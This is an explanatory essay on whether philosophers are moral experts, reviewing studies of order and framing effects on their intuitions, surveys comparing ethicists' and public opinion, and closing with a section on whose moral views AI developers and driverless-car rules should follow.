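Moral philosophers often use intuitions, their immediate judgments about particular cases, as evidence. For example, most people think that a doctor may not kill one healthy patient and use the patient's organs to save five others, and many philosophers count this judgment against any theory that permits the killing. Intuitions are poor evidence if they depend on how someone happens to present a case.

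A common reply, known as the expertise defence, is that experiments on laypeople reveal nothing about trained philosophers, just as most people's confusion about infinite numbers is no reason to distrust mathematicians. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this reply needs two factual claims, that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are better. The analogy with mathematics doesn't make either claim likely. Philosophers rarely get feedback on their moral judgments as clear as the feedback a mathematician gets from a failed proof.

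### The order of the trolley cases

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the expertise defence. They used several pairs of cases, including two versions of the trolley problem, which almost every moral philosopher knows. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone in front of the boxcar, killing that person but stopping the boxcar. Most people think pushing someone is worse than diverting the boxcar.

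In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The table shows how many people rated the actions in Switch and Push as equally good or bad.

| | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
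| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who see Push first usually condemn pushing, and many then condemn flipping the switch as well. People who see Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch but still condemn pushing. The order moved philosophers' judgments by 19 percentage points, so at least 19% of them would have answered differently in the other order. The shift was largest among the 91 ethicists in the bottom row, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

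*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) reports that in such experiments, order generally affects only judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only when the case comes straight after one in which they reject the proposed action. The trolley results mostly fit this pattern, since order changes opinions about Switch much more than opinions about Push.

### Whether philosophers adjust their principles to fit

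The usual justification for treating the two cases differently is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the man's death is the means of stopping the boxcar. In Switch, the plan would work just as well if nobody were on the sidetrack.

After the 2012 cases, participants were asked whether, in general, killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Among philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% said killing as a means was worse, as the doctrine of double effect holds, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first (Schwitzgebel 2012, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*).

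The order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, seemed to widen the gap. These asked, for example, whether a drunk driver who kills a girl is worse than one who hits a tree. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to judge the two cases in a pair differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. When both came in the opposite order, only 28% did. Among ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. Non-philosophers' answers did not shift this way, perhaps because many did not connect the general question about the doctrine with cases they had seen much earlier.

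Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers' skill in such cases consists largely of finding principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons. A reader of his post objected that inferring principles from judgments about cases is a respectable method in ethics. But the method works only if the judgments reflect the cases, and these judgments partly reflected the order in which people read the cases.

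### Reflection, expertise and the wording of a disaster

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a second experiment to address the possible objections that philosophers had answered too quickly or that only specialists in these problems count as experts. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

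Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across all participants, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a change from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for pushing changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. The philosophers were no less affected by the order than the other academics.

People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer and were less likely to rate the two trolley cases equally (39% against 54%). Reflection therefore changed their judgments, but the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced everyone else.

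The experiment also included the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. In the 2015 version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act, and participants choose between two programmes. The two columns below describe the same choice. The percentages cover only the first problem each person saw, and also include answers to a matching problem about a nuclear accident.

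| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 200 people will be saved | 600 people will die |
| Programme B | 1/4 chance of saving all 800, 3/4 chance of saving nobody | 1/4 chance that nobody will die, 3/4 chance that all 800 will die |
| Philosophers who chose B | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics who chose B | 43% | 83% |

The wording moved philosophers' choices by 47 points and other academics' by 40, and chance could easily produce that difference between the groups. Each participant then saw the other problem in the opposite wording, and these second answers were closer to an even split.

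The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the answers may be rational. If "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200, and "600 people will die" means *at least* 600, then A is a better choice under the first wording than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second problem, because the words had not changed. They also think that people familiar with the research would have known the numbers were exact.

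Philosophers who said they already knew about trolley problems and double effect (77% of the philosophers) were no less affected by order than the rest. The same was true of those who said they had a stable opinion on them (40%) and those who said they were experts on them (20%). Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. With only 99 specialists, this comparison doesn't show that they were more easily swayed than other philosophers, but it doesn't support the idea that they were less easily swayed either.

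The earlier finding about principles held up less well. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The confidence interval for this difference excludes the 16-point effect found in 2012. However, the second experiment left out the moral luck cases and put the disaster problems before the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to tell whether the original effect replicates.

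Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that the cases participants saw influenced their views on another principle. Some saw a case in which the bystander drops the victim through a trapdoor by pulling a lever, while others saw Push. Of the philosophers who saw the trapdoor case, 32% later said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming him less personally, compared with 22% of those who saw Push. The evidence that irrelevant factors change philosophers' verdicts on these cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change philosophers' principles.

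### Judging oneself and judging others

Tobia and colleagues tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which an army captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. He tells a visiting botanist that he will release the others if the botanist shoots one of them. Half the participants read that they were the botanist, and half that a man called Jim was.

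Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said that they would be morally obliged to shoot, and 53% said that Jim would be. The 62 philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% saying that they would be obliged and 9% saying that Jim would be. In a second experiment, 89% of philosophers thought that they could permissibly flip the trolley switch, but only 64% thought that a man called John could. Undergraduates in an earlier study had again shown the opposite pattern, with 65% saying that they could flip it and 90% saying that John could.

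If these results are right, philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are no more consistent. Tobia and colleagues considered whether philosophers hold themselves to a higher standard because they believe they have better motives. They replied that someone would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true. But the experiments were small. About thirty philosophers read each version of the captain's story, so the 27-point gap amounts to about eight people.

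In a later, larger study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five supposed biases, including this one. They found no significant difference in either group between judging oneself and judging others, and concluded that the effect probably does not exist.

Another of the five tests used a new case in which Carl, standing on a pier, sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He could attract the shark by making loud noises, but a fisherman swimming between them would be killed. Half the participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other half, the sentence ended with "the fisherman being killed". All the participants had already read that the noises would save the five swimmers and kill the fisherman.

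The change of wording significantly affected laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. A reader suggested that the change may have hinted at Carl's intention, which some people consider morally relevant. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants to kill anybody, so laypeople who answered for that reason had misread the case, and the philosophers had still done better.

Across all five tests combined, presentation significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers were less affected than laypeople in the shark case and in a version of the disease problem, though the wording of the disease problem still influenced them. Wiegmann acknowledged that the difference in the shark case would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The difference in the disease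 problem would, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage for philosophers six years earlier.

The two studies used different comparison groups, which may explain their conflicting results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other highly educated people, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. If general education makes people slightly less susceptible to this wording, both results could be correct, and philosophers' advantage over laypeople would come from that education rather than from studying ethics. But professional training doesn't always help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the wording of the disease problem than college students.

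### Rini's objection

The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that these experiments did not test the right skill. She points out that laypeople have to form a new judgment about a trolley case, whereas most philosophers only have to remember an old one. She has used the example of Peter Singer, who has been writing for decades about whether a person who would save a drowning child must also give to distant famine victims. If asked that question, he would not need to work out an answer, and the order of the questions should not affect what he remembers.

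Since order did affect some philosophers, Rini infers that they had no settled answer to remember. Perhaps they had never formed an opinion on these cases, or knew that their opinion varied. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. A careful philosopher might have as many unreliable reactions as anyone else but build theories only on "considered judgments", John Rawls's term for judgments that are confident and stable over time. An experiment that forces everyone to answer would not detect this skill.

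The 2015 experiment partly answers this objection, because philosophers who said their opinions were stable were as easily swayed as the rest. Rini doubts that such self-reports mean much, since few professionals like to describe their own views as unstable. She would prefer to test philosophers on the intuitions they rely on in their published work. Nobody has run that experiment on a useful scale, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman also expect that leading writers on the trolley problem would give the same answers in either order. They looked informally at published papers on the problem and saw no strong link between the order in which an author presented the cases and the author's conclusions.

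Rini's defence applies to fewer philosophers than it may seem to. Philosophers who have written about a case for years may have stable views on it, but hospitals and governments usually ask ethicists about new cases. Ethicists then have no earlier answer to recall and must form a judgment as everyone else does.

Other critics question whether order effects are serious. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood note that order also affects what people see and hear, yet nobody concludes that the senses are useless. They add that a person may learn something from the first case that properly changes her view of the second. Learning could plausibly explain order effects in a student who has never heard of trolley problems, but it is a much less plausible explanation for an ethicist who teaches them. The comparison with the senses is a stronger objection because it shows that the size and number of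 order effects matter more than their existence, but many of the effects in these experiments were large.

Philosophers could also rely less on verdicts and more on judgments about which features of a case are morally relevant, such as whether the agent uses someone as a means. James Andow tested whether the manipulations that change laypeople's verdicts also change their judgments of relevance. He found little evidence that they do and thought this shifted the burden of proof to critics of moral intuition, though he did not consider it a strong defence. A person can correctly identify everything relevant and still weigh it badly, so even completely stable judgments of relevance would not make her verdicts reliable.

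### The Defining Issues Test

Philosophers perform well on some tests of reasoning. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, they are unusually good at simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students are better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments and evidence. Philosophers also score high on the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s to measure moral reasoning.

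Rest based the test on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops from avoiding punishment, to following rules and meeting others' expectations, to applying general principles. In one dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. For each dilemma, the test-taker reads twelve considerations and ranks the four most important, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is roughly the percentage of points that go to considerations from the highest level of Kohlberg's theory. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third on every dilemma gets 6 out of every 10 points, or 60%.

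In Rest's published figures, a group of doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science averaged about 65, and American adults in general about 40. But the score does not depend on whether the test-taker decides that the man should steal the drug, so two people can score equally well while giving opposite answers. The test measures which reasons people find important, and its scoring is based on the assumption that appeals to principle are the best ones.

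Critics have argued that the test rewards a vocabulary that philosophers learn in their training. Kohlberg drew on Kant and Rawls to describe the highest level, so it isn't surprising that people who study Kant and Rawls choose the matching answers. Rest included some impressive-sounding but meaningless items to catch people who were attracted by the language, but these don't remove the advantage of having read the theory behind the scoring.

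In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues found that conservative students raised their scores on the test when they answered as they thought a left-wing radical would. They could evidently recognize the high-scoring answers but did not normally prefer them, so their original scores partly reflected their politics. Supporters of the test replied that its scores carry information beyond politics and verbal ability. Even if they are right, that information is about how people reason, which supports a claim to weak expertise more than a claim to strong expertise.

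### Why stable judgments can still be wrong

When a group's answers shift with the wording of a question, that limits how reliable the group can be. Suppose that one of the two programmes in the disease problem is morally better. If it is the risky one, 79% of the philosophers chose correctly under one wording and 32% under the other, an average of about 56%. If it is the safe one, 21% and 68% chose correctly, an average of about 44%. Either way, the philosophers were right no more than about 56% of the time. The other academics averaged 63% if the risky programme is better and 37% if the safe one is, so the philosophers did better only if the safe programme is the right choice, and the experiment can't show whether it is.

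Perhaps neither programme is better, since each leads to 600 deaths on average. Both answers are then acceptable, and the only fault is to let the wording decide.

A philosopher, like a convinced slaveholder, can be consistently wrong. She may have formed her view of a case years ago under an irrelevant influence and repeated it ever since. Rini accepts that this could have happened when philosophers first encountered cases that are now familiar.

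The order in which philosophers first encountered cases could even have influenced a judgment that most of the profession shares. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka discussed cases in which the sidetrack loops back to the main track, so that turning the trolley saves the five only because it hits the one. Most moral philosophers think that turning it is permissible. But they first read about such a case alongside the ordinary trolley problem, which may have made turning the trolley look acceptable. Otsuka gave his undergraduates a case like Push and then a looping case, before they had heard of the ordinary version. Most of those who voted in a show of hands said that turning the trolley was wrong.

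## What ethicists believe and how it differs from public opinion

Few people have an opinion about runaway trolleys before a researcher asks, but most have already made up their minds about abortion or the death penalty. Researchers have also asked philosophers and bioethicists about these subjects, sometimes in wording close to that of public opinion polls.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The respondents work in every branch of philosophy, so many are not ethicists. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 824 American bioethicists, is the main source for that field. According to Leah Pierson's online summary, *Survey*, the team contacted 1,713 people who had presented at the field's annual American conference or belonged to a training programme, and 48% responded.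 These are still the latest large surveys of the two groups' views on practical moral questions.

The table compares their answers with polls of the American public. The public figures on abortion, capital punishment, diet and assisted dying come from Gallup. The other two come from Gregg's summary in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (2024).

| Question | Philosophers or bioethicists | American public |
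|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible? | 82% of philosophers (first trimester), 87% of bioethicists | 44% in 2020, 52% in 2022 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | 18% of philosophers | 54% in 2020 |
| Is eating meat permissible? | 48% of philosophers | no matching poll; about 5% were vegetarian or vegan in 2023 |
| May doctors help patients to end their own lives? | 59% of bioethicists | 53% in 2024 |
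| Is paying for organs permissible? | 15% of bioethicists | about half |
| Does age matter in saving lives? | 63% of bioethicists: equally important at any age | tends to favour younger patients for ventilators or vaccines |

Bioethicists are more permissive about abortion than the American public, by about 35 points on two measures. Overall, 87% of bioethicists accept abortion, against 52% of the public, and 41% accept it always or almost always, against 7% of the public who find it morally acceptable in all cases. The 7% comes from a March 2022 Pew Research Center poll, in which another 24% found abortion morally acceptable in most cases. Gregg quotes these Pew percentages to show how far bioethicists are from the public. But another 21% told Pew that abortion was not a moral issue, and they presumably don't condemn it. Adding them raises the Pew total from 31% to 52%, which is what Gallup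 found two months later.

On assisted dying, the wording of the question affects the answers more than who is answering. In 2024, 53% of Americans told Gallup that doctor-assisted suicide was morally acceptable, 66% said the law should let doctors help a patient in severe pain to commit suicide, and 71% were in favour when the question described a doctor ending an incurable patient's life "by some painless means". The bioethicists' 59% falls inside this range, so there is no good evidence of a gap between them and the public.

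Bioethicists and the public differ about as much over payment for organs as over abortion, but on payment the bioethicists are stricter, so they are not simply more permissive than the public.

The question about age is the hardest to compare. Respondents had to choose the age at which it is most important to prevent a death. Most answered "equally important", which readers of Pierson's summary found bizarre, since hardly anyone would be indifferent between giving one person an extra hour and another an extra thirty years. Pierson suspects that some people gave this answer because they were unsure how to choose between, for example, a child of ten and an adult of 25. Polls about ventilators use a more concrete question.

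The survey also missed many people who do ethics for a living. Bernard Lo, a physician whose commentary appeared beside Gregg's, points out that American hospitals have about 27,000 ethics consultants, while only 1,749 people met the survey's criteria. Consultants at Catholic hospitals, for example, would often have been ineligible, so the survey probably understates opposition to abortion and assisted dying. Pierson argues that a looser definition of "bioethicist" would have meant worse contact details and fewer replies.

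### Agreement about cases, disagreement about theory

Philosophers have a reputation for never agreeing, and some writers conclude that nobody in ethics knows anything. They argue that when equally able people are evenly divided, each of them should suspend judgment. The philosopher Mark Boespflug tested whether ethicists are evenly divided by asking them about roughly 100 issues in two studies. For the first, he recruited through two popular philosophy blogs and used the answers of 364 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, about nine in ten of them ethicists. Because blog readers who volunteer may be unusual, he then invited 136 ethicists from a random selection of American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

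In both studies, large majorities of ethicists agreed on most practical questions. Of those in the second study who weren't undecided, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. In the first study, 85% of those who worked on punishment would make the death penalty illegal. Everyone in the second study condemned chattel slavery and killing people for their religious beliefs. Ethicists were about evenly split on only a few matters, including zoos and hiring preferences based on race or gender.

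Boespflug's question about abortion law was nearly the same as one Gallup asked in 2023, so it allows the closest comparison between ethicists and the public.

| Abortion should generally be legal in the | Ethicists | American public |
|---|---|---|
| first trimester | 91% | 69% |
| second trimester | 82.5% | 37% |
| third trimester | 51% | 22% |

The ethicists' figures leave out the undecided, which slightly exaggerates the gap between ethicists and the public. The gap is still twice as wide for abortion in the second trimester as in the first, so a single question about abortion can't show where the two groups differ most.

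Bioethicists also agree on many questions. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports that 95% of 200 scholars thought patients should be allowed to refuse beneficial treatment and 83.5% saw a moral duty to be vaccinated. They disagreed most about transgender issues, such as puberty blockers for children, on which about a third had no opinion. *Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research*, which covers other questions from the survey of 824 bioethicists, found broad opposition to publishing instructions for making a virus that could cause a pandemic, but disagreement over whether research in poor countries may follow local standards of care.

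Philosophers show no such agreement on moral theory. In the PhilPapers Survey, 32% favoured deontology, which bases ethics on duties and rights; 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Some chose more than one. The ethicists in Boespflug's study were similarly divided.

He takes this as a reason to trust their practical conclusions, since people with rival theories seem to have reached them separately. But ethicists may instead start from shared verdicts and fit different theories to them, as the Belmont commissioners seem to have done. Those verdicts could come from shared politics, which ethicists can have even when they disagree about moral theory.

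Boespflug anticipated this objection, because liberals in his samples outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. He replied that conservatism did not reliably predict an ethicist's answers. His figures give this reply little support on the most disputed questions. In the first study, 11% of conservatives would generally allow abortion in the first trimester, compared with 91% of the whole sample, and 21% of conservatives thought physician-assisted death permissible, compared with 78% of those who worked on the subject. Conservatives in the second study gave more liberal answers, but nearly all their percentages are multiples of a quarter or a third, which suggests there were about four of them.

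Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), in *An empirical perspective on moral expertise*, surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They widely accepted that philosophers are better at *analysing* moral problems, which is close to what Mintz-Woo calls weak expertise. Most also thought that philosophers are better at *judging* them, as a strong expert would be, but they were more divided on this. These findings are poor evidence that sceptics about moral expertise are wrong, since members of most professions would say that their training is worth something.

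### Reflection or selection

Pierson gave the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck two possible reasons why bioethicists differ from the public. Years of reading and thinking may have changed their minds, or the field may attract people who already held these views. Only the first explanation would suggest that bioethicists know something the public doesn't.

The makeup of the field makes it plausible that bioethicists' views reflect who enters it. In the survey, 81% of bioethicists were white, and most had a parent with a postgraduate education. Pierson and Gibert say in *Emily Largent and Govind Persad*, an episode of their podcast, that 87% called themselves liberal, compared with 25% of Americans.

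A rough calculation can show how much politics alone might explain. Suppose that bioethicists hold the same opinions as other people who share their politics, and that half the public accepts a practice. Let *L* be the percentage of liberals who accept it and *N* the percentage of everyone else who does. Then 0.25*L* + 0.75*N* = 50, and the percentage of bioethicists who accept the practice is 0.87*L* + 0.13*N*.

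If politics alone explained the gap between bioethicists and the public on abortion, which 87% of bioethicists accept, about 95% of liberals and 35% of other people would have to accept it. That split is somewhat too neat, but American liberals do overwhelmingly accept abortion, so politics could account for most of the gap. For payment for organs, which 15% of bioethicists accept, the same explanation would require 8% of liberals and 64% of everyone else to accept it. That would be an extraordinary split over something the parties rarely argue about, so something more specific to bioethics must be involved.

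One reader of Pierson's summary, who works with bioethicists, suggested that the field's history explains their views. Bioethics developed in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, so people in the field learn to protect vulnerable patients and to distrust any calculation that singles out a group. That could explain both their opposition to buying kidneys, which mostly poor people would sell, and their reluctance to rank patients by age. If so, training does change minds, but perhaps by passing on a professional outlook rather than by exposing people to better arguments.

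The split between religious and nonreligious bioethicists suggests that their views reflect who enters the field rather than what they learn there. Räsänen and colleagues found that 60.5% of the theists in their survey rejected the claim that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of the atheists. On voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%. These people read the same journals and know the same arguments, yet they differ as sharply as one would expect of believers and unbelievers who had never studied bioethics. Studying bioethics could also lead people to give up religion, but that explanation would need evidence that they gave it up after entering the field.

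The best evidence that reflection shapes ethicists' views concerns meat. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were far more likely to condemn eating it than professors in other fields, who are also mostly liberal. In the classroom experiments, an article and a discussion were enough to change many students' opinions. The evidence on assisted dying points slightly the other way. The specialists in Boespflug's study, who had presumably thought about it most, supported the majority view a little less than other ethicists did.

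The PhilPapers Survey polled some of the same philosophers in 2009 and 2020. On most questions, the balance of their opinions moved by less than two percentage points. The largest change was a 5.9-point swing towards not diverting the trolley. This suggests that established philosophers rarely change their minds, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out. People may also do most of their rethinking as students. The 2009 survey had no questions about abortion, the death penalty or meat.

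Some critics attribute bioethicists' views to group loyalty. A reader of Pierson's summary noticed that 87% of bioethicists accept abortion, but only 22% would let parents choose embryos for traits such as eye colour. The reader thought it absurd that a woman may end a pregnancy for almost any reason but may not choose among embryos when she can't use them all. Others replied that abortion involves a woman's control over her own body, and that few respondents would have been thinking of abortions for eye colour. The reader answered that which embryo a woman carries also concerns her body, and that abortions of girls are common enough in some countries for an expert to have considered them. The replies show that the two answers need not contradict each other, but the survey did not collect respondents' reasons, so it is unclear whether they had these in mind.

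To separate reflection from selection, researchers would have to survey people before they begin studying ethics and again over the following years. They would need to include students who drop out, since a field can also become uniform because dissenters leave, and a comparison group of similar people who did something else, such as applicants a programme narrowly rejected. If selection explains the gap, new students should already differ from the public on the first day. If reflection explains it, they should start out closer to the public and then move towards ethicists' views, and religious and conservative students should move in the same direction as the rest. Nobody has published such a study of bioethicists.

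### Which moral opinions spread

If reflection gives ethicists better opinions, one might expect the public to adopt them eventually. On some questions, public opinion has been moving toward theirs. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, report that American support for legal abortion whenever the woman wants it rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. Support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries fell from 40% in 1974 to 14%.

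*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) explains such trends by the kinds of arguments available on each side. Nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty. Loyalty, authority and purity also matter to conservatives but much less to liberals. An opinion therefore has what the paper calls an argument advantage if harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion.

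Suppose that liberals and conservatives are equally numerous, and that half of each group holds an opinion with such an advantage. Everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person. Conservatives who hear an argument against their own view change their minds 20% of the time, whichever view they hold. Liberals do so 20% of the time if the argument favours the advantaged opinion, but only 10% of the time if it opposes it. Among 1,000 liberals, 250 of the 500 opponents hear an argument for the opinion and 50 of them adopt it, while 250 of the 500 supporters hear an argument against it and 25 of them abandon it. Support among liberals rises to 52.5%. Among 1,000 conservatives, 50 people move each way, so support stays at 50%.

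In the next round, however, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for the advantaged opinion, because more liberals now hold it. Conservative support rises by a quarter of a percentage point and keeps rising as long as it is behind liberal support. Both groups end up moving in the same direction, with liberals ahead.

Strimling and colleagues tested this on 33 issues, using surveys from 94 societies. They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side, then compared the results with how opinion had changed. The correlation between argument advantage and how fast opinions spread was 0.63 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83), so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest, with the odds of a person accepting it almost doubling every ten years. An earlier paper, *Predicting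 how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022), used the theory to forecast opinion up to 2030, which is a harder test than explaining past trends.

Eriksson and colleagues found that on 35 American issues, the opinions that were gaining ground were more common among liberals and among people with high verbal ability. Ethicists are mostly liberal and work with words for a living, so under the theory one would expect them to adopt such opinions early, whether or not they are good judges of moral questions and even if they had never studied ethics.

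A group can also adopt a view before the public does and still be wrong. American professors supported eugenics before most of the public did, and by 1937 most of the public supported it too. Few ethicists would welcome some of the trends in the global study. Support for giving immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, although arguments from fairness strongly favour equal rights, and acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly. If the spread of an opinion showed that it was correct, these changes would count as progress too.

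A more careful defence is that opinions with an argument advantage spread because harm, fairness and liberty are good reasons, and purity and authority usually aren't. If so, the public is learning what ethicists learned first. That may be true, but a conservative who thinks that authority and purity matter would describe the same trend as a loss, and the data fit both descriptions. The defence has to start from a judgment about which reasons are good, and the spread of an opinion adds little support for that judgment. This is a serious problem for the hindsight test, because if ethicists and later generations respond to the same kinds of arguments, their agreement isn't independent evidence that either group is right.

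### Whether bioethics should follow the public

Pierson and colleagues regard the gap between bioethicists and the public as a problem because bioethicists influence hospitals and governments, and patients may not accept advice that conflicts with their own values. Pierson also told Kusterbeck that a homogeneous field may concentrate on the problems of privileged people. Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, also want to reduce the gap. Cranston (2024), in *At the Table or On the Menu*, an article for a Christian medical association, takes the survey as proof that the field is as far to the left as its conservative critics had always said.

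Gregg, who teaches government at the University of Texas, replies that bending to public opinion to win trust makes for "poor bioethics". He expects bioethicists to disagree with the public because, in his view, they have special training, judge more objectively, rely on evidence, and know how to balance competing values. He would welcome agreement only if the public had first learned the facts and heard the arguments.

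Gregg is right that a field that copied the polls would add nothing to them. His claim that bioethicists judge more objectively is more doubtful, because he offers no evidence for it, and philosophers were no better than other academics at resisting the influence of wording in the disease problem. Bioethicists may also learn the same mistakes from their shared training. Gregg concedes that the public can know things from experience that experts miss, as cancer patients did in 1950.

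On Pierson and Gibert's podcast, two of the survey's other authors took positions between these. Govind Persad, a law professor, said that a difference between bioethicists and the public matters only when there is no good reason for it. About one in ten Americans tell pollsters that the earth is flat, for example, and there is good reason for fewer bioethicists to believe it. Emily Largent, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that these questions often have an objectively true answer, so disagreement alone did not trouble her. She was more concerned about bioethicists who advise on policy or on individual patients, because the public may see their advice as illegitimate if few people share the values behind it. Some think consultants should therefore lay out the options neutrally. Pierson objected that there would be little point in consulting an ethicist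 unless some options were better than others.

A more diverse field could still disagree with the public, but its members would be less likely to share the same mistakes. The case for diversity is strongest in hospitals. Lo cites a large national study in which 51.3% of the patients who were the subject of ethics consultations were not white, compared with 19% of the bioethicists Pierson surveyed.

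## Expert or public moral opinion as a target for AI systems

A company that trains a chatbot influences the moral advice that millions of people receive. An AI system's alignment target is the set of values or judgments that its developers train it to follow. Developers can take these from ethicists, the public, or both.

### Where moral opinion enters an AI system

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict text. That writing contains many moral opinions, and developers add more in three main ways.

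Some AI companies write down principles for their models. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, developed constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its own answers to fit a list of principles and then learns from the revised versions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

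Developers also ask human raters to compare several answers to the same question, then train the model to be more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may never state a principle, so their values stay implicit in thousands of choices. Tests of moral reasoning influence models less directly, since a developer who wants a better score will adjust the model to suit whoever wrote the marking scheme.

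In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out that these techniques don't settle whose opinion to use. Both philosophers and a random sample of citizens can write a constitution or rate answers.

### Which victims a driverless car should choose

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving, chaired by a former constitutional judge. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a Catholic bishop. In its 2017 report, the commission forbade cars to choose among victims of an unavoidable crash by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It put people before animals and property. It allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries in general, but not programming that weighs one victim's life against another's.

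The Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at MIT, asked the public about such crashes. Millions of visitors chose between two outcomes, such as hitting an elderly pedestrian or a child. They tended to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The public agreed with the German commission about animals, partly agreed about numbers, and disagreed about age.

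The disagreement about age is probably smaller than it looks. The site's visitors chose to take part, many were young men, and they had no way to say that age should not count. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it. In 2021, Germany wrote the commission's ban on weighing personal characteristics into its law on driverless cars, and no good evidence shows that this went against public opinion.

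Most driving doesn't involve choosing whom to harm. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 ethicists about ordinary traffic. In one story, a parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light. Versions of the story varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether they stopped or sped up, and whether the trip ended safely or in a minor collision. The ethicists rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

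The study used a questionnaire to sort nearly all the ethicists into three groups, according to whether they cared most about character, rules or results. The three groups did not differ significantly in how these features affected their ratings. Cecchini and colleagues conclude that designers could base a car's decisions on judgments that ethicists share. But the study classified people by comparing their scores with other participants'. This method tends to produce groups of similar size (here 149, 146 and 142) even if most people hold much the same mixture of views, so the ethicists' theories may not have differed much to begin with.

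The ratings also depended heavily on whether the ethicists read the stories or watched them as video clips. Readers gave rule-breaking drivers an average of 5.2 and law-abiding drivers 3.8, while viewers gave rule-breakers 3.3 and law-abiding drivers 4.9. A car company that consulted only the readers would conclude that ethicists prefer drivers who speed up at yellow lights. The driver's character mattered most overall, and it is not obvious how to program that into a driverless car.

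### Judging the machine or its designers

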